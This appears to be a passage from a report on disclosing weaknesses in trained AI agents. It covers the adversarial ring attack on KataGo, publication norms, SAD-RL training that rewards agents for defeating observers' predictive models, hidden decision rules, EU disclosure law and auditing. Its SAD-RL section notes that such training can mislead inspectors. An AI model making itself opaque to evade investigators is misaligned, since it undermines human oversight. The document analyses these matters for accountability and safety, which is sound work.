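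Publishing a weakness makes the biggest difference to attackers who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a group that Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. This zone was large for the ring attack, because finding the attack took a research team and a lot of computing power, while using it took some skill at Go and a few sentences of advice. Publishing the Hex agent's low scores for dead cells gives attackers very little, since nobody has yet shown how to win a game with them.

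Researchers can sometimes reduce the danger by publishing a result without the code, the trained adversary or the game records. Withholding these protects against people who need ready-made tools, but it would have done less to protect Go programs from human players.

Shevlane and Dafoe propose that researchers deciding whether to publish ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If everyone reasons this way, everyone publishes, even when general restraint would have worked.

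### Interpretability findings that help other developers

Publishing a study of an agent's insides might also help people build more capable systems. This is a different danger from the one Lovering and colleagues describe, because the reader wants to build a better agent instead of beating an existing one. Researchers disagree about its size in the online discussion *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. (Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's computation piece by piece.)

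One commenter argues that publishing interpretability research helps safety far more than it speeds up other work, because so few people work on interpretability and so many on making systems more capable. Another replies that the research has been harmless only because it is not yet good. If someone understood AlphaGo well enough to write the program by hand, the same insight would probably help others build stronger systems. On this view, the more useful the research becomes for safety, the more it also helps capabilities, so researchers can't easily publish findings that help only with safety.

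Another commenter objects that secrecy makes sense only if one thinks of interpretability as a single great insight. Tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and correct them, so a tool kept secret will remain poor. The commenter would accept somewhat faster progress in AI in return for tools that let everyone examine their models.

No one in the discussion has measurements that would settle the matter. The argument about tools is convincing for methods such as probes, which are useful to many developers and don't reveal any particular agent's weakness. It doesn't support publishing a list of positions that a deployed agent gets wrong. A researcher can publish the method and send the list to the developer.

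### Training an agent to be hard to predict

Developers can also try to make secrecy part of the agent. Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, train agents to behave in ways that opponents find hard to model. After each episode, a small decision tree learns to predict the agent's actions from part of the record. Its accuracy $A$ on another part then lowers the agent's final reward:

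$$R=\bigl[(1-\lambda)R_{\text{task}}+\lambda(1-2A)\bigr](N-t)$$

In a grid world, $R_{\text{task}}$ is 1 if the agent reached its goal and −1 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much concealment counts, $N$ is the number of steps allowed, and $t$ is the number the agent used.

Suppose the agent reaches its goal after 40 of 100 steps, with $\lambda=0.5$. If the tree predicts 90% of its actions, the reward is (0.5 − 0.4) × 60 = 6. If the tree predicts 40%, the reward is (0.5 + 0.1) × 60 = 36. The reward therefore strongly favors routes that reach the goal but that the tree predicts poorly.

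In the grid world, an observer who doesn't know the goal tries to block the agent with obstacles. A weight of $\lambda=0.8$ best balanced reaching the goal with escaping prediction. In a second game, a minnow must cross an arena without being caught by a shark, and a weight of 0.5 worked best. That minnow swam briefly towards the shark and then curved away past it, while an ordinary minnow took a more direct route. With higher weights, agents became erratic and performed their tasks worse.

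The agents were not simply acting at random. When Shymanski and colleagues added noise to an ordinary minnow until its actions were as random on average as theirs, it was still easier to predict.

The method's value as a defence is still uncertain because the decision trees were deliberately shallow and the opponents followed fixed rules. Shymanski and colleagues expect their agents to hold up better against opponents that learn, but they haven't tested this. An attacker who trains a neural network to copy the agent may still predict it well.

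Predictability is a weakness in some games but not in others. A rock-paper-scissors player whose next move is known will lose, but in Hex or Go, where both players see the whole board, a perfect player could announce its replies in advance without doing any worse. KataGo mishandles rings of stones because it misjudges the position, and making its other moves less predictable would not correct that.

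### When a hidden rule backfires

Hiding a rule can even harm the organisation that hides it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a bank that decides on loans while applicants try to improve their figures, for example by holding more credit cards. The bank expects this and sets its threshold high enough to allow for it. Ghalme and colleagues compare what happens when applicants know the bank's rule $f$ with what happens when they have to estimate it as $\hat f$. They call the difference in the bank's error rate the price of opacity:

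$$\text{err}(f,\hat f)-\text{err}(f,f)$$

The first rule in each bracket is the one the bank applies, and the second is the one the applicants respond to.

A small example shows how large the harm can become. Suppose the bank wants to approve everyone whose true score is at least 50, and applicants can raise their score by up to 10 points. The bank sets the threshold at 60. If it publishes the threshold, everyone with a true score between 50 and 60 raises their score to 60 and gets a loan, as the bank intended.

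Now suppose the bank keeps the threshold secret and applicants believe that it is 58. Those between 50 and 58 raise their scores to 58, and those between 58 and 60 do nothing. The bank refuses them all, so a two-point error in the applicants' guess makes the bank misjudge everyone between 50 and 60. If they guess 62 instead, applicants between 50 and 52 give up because they cannot reach 62.

In an experiment with about 20,000 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper, the price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few earlier decisions, and still about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. With few examples to learn from, about half of the creditworthy applicants whom a published rule would have approved were refused.

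Hiding the rule can also help the bank, since applicants' wrong guesses sometimes correct the bank's own mistakes. The bank wants creditworthy applicants to succeed, so it loses money when they are confused, but a Go program loses nothing when an attacker is confused. The finding matters for agents that deal with people who adapt in good faith, such as drivers who decide where to wait for passengers. A firm that hides its rule from such people is less able to predict what they will do.

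Later work supports the warning under other assumptions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who see only earlier rules, such as university applicants who may know last year's cutoff. If they respond to a weighted average of past rules, hiding the current one can greatly increase the number of mistakes the decision-maker must allow for.

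A decision-maker can also disclose part of a rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) studies a decision-maker that announces a set of possible rules, for example a range that contains the threshold. The decision-maker chooses the set and the true rule together to make its decisions as accurate as possible. A bank might prefer this to hiding or publishing its rule, but a refused applicant would still not know which rule had decided the case.

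### What deliberate opacity does to accountability

Shymanski and colleagues penalise an agent whenever a small decision tree can predict its actions. Investigators use such trees to describe what an agent does, so the training works against one of their tools and may leave no short, accurate description to find. An inspector who judges the agent by watching it could be misled in the same way as an opponent.

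Even when an agent is hard to predict from outside, a forum that can run its policy can still search for the smallest change that would have altered a decision, or replay an episode with one action replaced. A developer who trains for concealment should therefore have to keep the logs, the weights and a working simulator, and give investigators access to them. The developer can also explain why concealment was necessary and how they chose $\lambda$.

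That arrangement hides the agent's workings from opponents but lets a forum examine them. It does little for people like the loan applicants, who need to know enough to contest a decision about themselves. European law is meant to give different people different parts of the information.

### Rights to an explanation and duties of confidence

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer wanted to know how the firm had reached that assessment. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that people in this position are entitled to an explanation that enables them to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

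According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the firm can't meet this duty by describing every step in detail, because the description would not be concise and intelligible. If the firm believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see.

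This solution suits the problem of exploitable weaknesses fairly well, because a customer can challenge a refusal without seeing the model, and an official can check the secret part. But authorities will need time and expertise to do the weighing, and Mondaq expects disputes over when and how firms should consult them.

Customers can also pool the explanations they receive to copy a model. Ghalme and colleagues mention a campaign in Germany that collected data from volunteers to reconstruct the secret credit-scoring method of the company SCHUFA. A court weighing a single request may overlook this risk.

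The ruling concerns automated decisions about people, while the EU's AI Act covers a wider range of systems. Three of the Act's articles divide information among different audiences.

| Article | Who receives information | What they receive | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Organisations that use a high-risk system | Instructions that include its capabilities, limits and known risks | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into products |
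| 78 | Authorities and others who apply the Act | Information they need for their work, which they must keep confidential | 2 August 2025 in the original Act |
| 86 | People whom certain high-risk decisions significantly affect | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026 in the original Act |

The EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law postpones the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including Article 13. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the two new dates when these sections will apply and says the delay leaves time to finish the technical standards developers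 will use to comply.

Articles 78 and 86 are in a different chapter. Article 86 may still be hard to rely on until December 2027, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that define those systems are among the postponed sections.

Article 13 is the most important of the three for the water company. If its pump agent counted as a safety component of the water supply, the firm that trained the agent would have to tell the company about known circumstances in which the agent becomes dangerous. The company could then limit what the agent does. Article 86 would not help the flooded householders, because it excludes critical infrastructure such as water supply.

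A weakness disclosed under Article 13 is less likely to stay confidential when many organisations use the same system. If a thousand companies receive the same warning in their instructions, an attacker will probably obtain a copy. Developers can reduce the danger by stating the operating limit ("do not stop two pumps within a minute") instead of the inputs that trigger the fault.

Article 78 protects trade secrets, source code, and the conduct of inspections and audits. An authority can still use a secret finding to benefit the public, by ordering a repair or taking a system off the market. But none of the three articles gives the general public a right to hear about a weakness.

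### How outsiders can report a flaw

Laws like these cover what companies must reveal, but outsiders often find the weakness first, as they did with KataGo, and they need a safe way to report it. *The Pitfalls* notes that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and that developers have told some researchers to remove parts of their findings. Security researchers faced lawsuits and attacks on their reputations for decades before many companies began to welcome their reports.

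Companies now often publish a contact for such reports, and some pay for them through programmes called bug bounties. *The Pitfalls* warns that some of these programmes are not run in good faith, and that their terms may prohibit the research they invite. A government body can sometimes act as an intermediary when the company and the person reporting the weakness don't trust each other.

AI also makes it harder to know whom to tell. If a model reveals private data from its training set, the developer, the owner of the data and the people it describes all have a claim to be warned, and their interests may conflict. With a trained agent, one firm may have built the network, another may have trained it further, and a third may run it. The operator should usually be told immediately, because it can restrict the agent while the other firms work on a fix.

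The finder also needs a date after which publication is allowed, because otherwise a developer can accept the report and do nothing. But the finder may then publish a working attack while the developer is still trying in good faith to repair the agent. For learned agents, it would be better to base the date on how long the operator needs to put safeguards in place, as well as how long the repair takes, and to allow an extension if someone independent confirms that the work is continuing.

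### Auditors and the public's trust

An outside auditor could examine weights and activations that the company would never publish, and report any weaknesses to the company without revealing them to attackers. Some AI companies have already let outside evaluators test models before release.

Confidential disclosure of this kind gets most of the benefit of the private warning in the model. It raises the chance of a leak because a few more people know the weakness. If that chance rose from 0.2 to 0.25, the expected harm from three months of exposure would rise from 0.6 to 0.75. An auditor who got a slow developer to finish even one month earlier would more than make up for that increase.

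But the public can't see whether the auditor does this. People who can't judge a system themselves rely on institutions to judge it for them, as they do with bridges and medicines, and *The Pitfalls* argues that AI needs such institutions too. When a company chooses and pays its auditor and is the only one to read the report, the auditor is only advising the company, and the public has little reason to trust the audit. If accountability requires a forum that can question the company and expose it to consequences, the auditor must at least be able to report to a regulator when the company ignores a serious finding.

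Auditors also lack a standard way to check interpretability experiments, as Lan, Oozeer and colleagues point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. They describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a network. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made the results incomparable. An auditor who declares that an agent has learned a concept it lacked could run into the same problem, and if the evidence is confidential, no third study will explain the disagreement.

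The auditor can publish some of this evidence without helping attackers. It can announce in advance what kinds of attack it will try and how much computing power it will use, and afterwards report how many serious weaknesses it found and how many remain. It can also publish a cryptographic commitment to the full report on the day the audit ends. When the report comes out after the repair, anyone can check it against the commitment to confirm that nobody has softened it.

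In computer security, companies often hire outside experts and commit in advance to publishing their report. It would be worth asking AI companies to make the same promise, with a delay for repairs. The promise is hardest to keep when no repair exists. In that case, the public could still learn that a serious weakness remains and what the operator has done to contain it, while the auditor withholds the details. How much the auditor must withhold depends on the weakness. Even a one-line summary of KataGo's weakness, for example, would have helped a good player exploit it.
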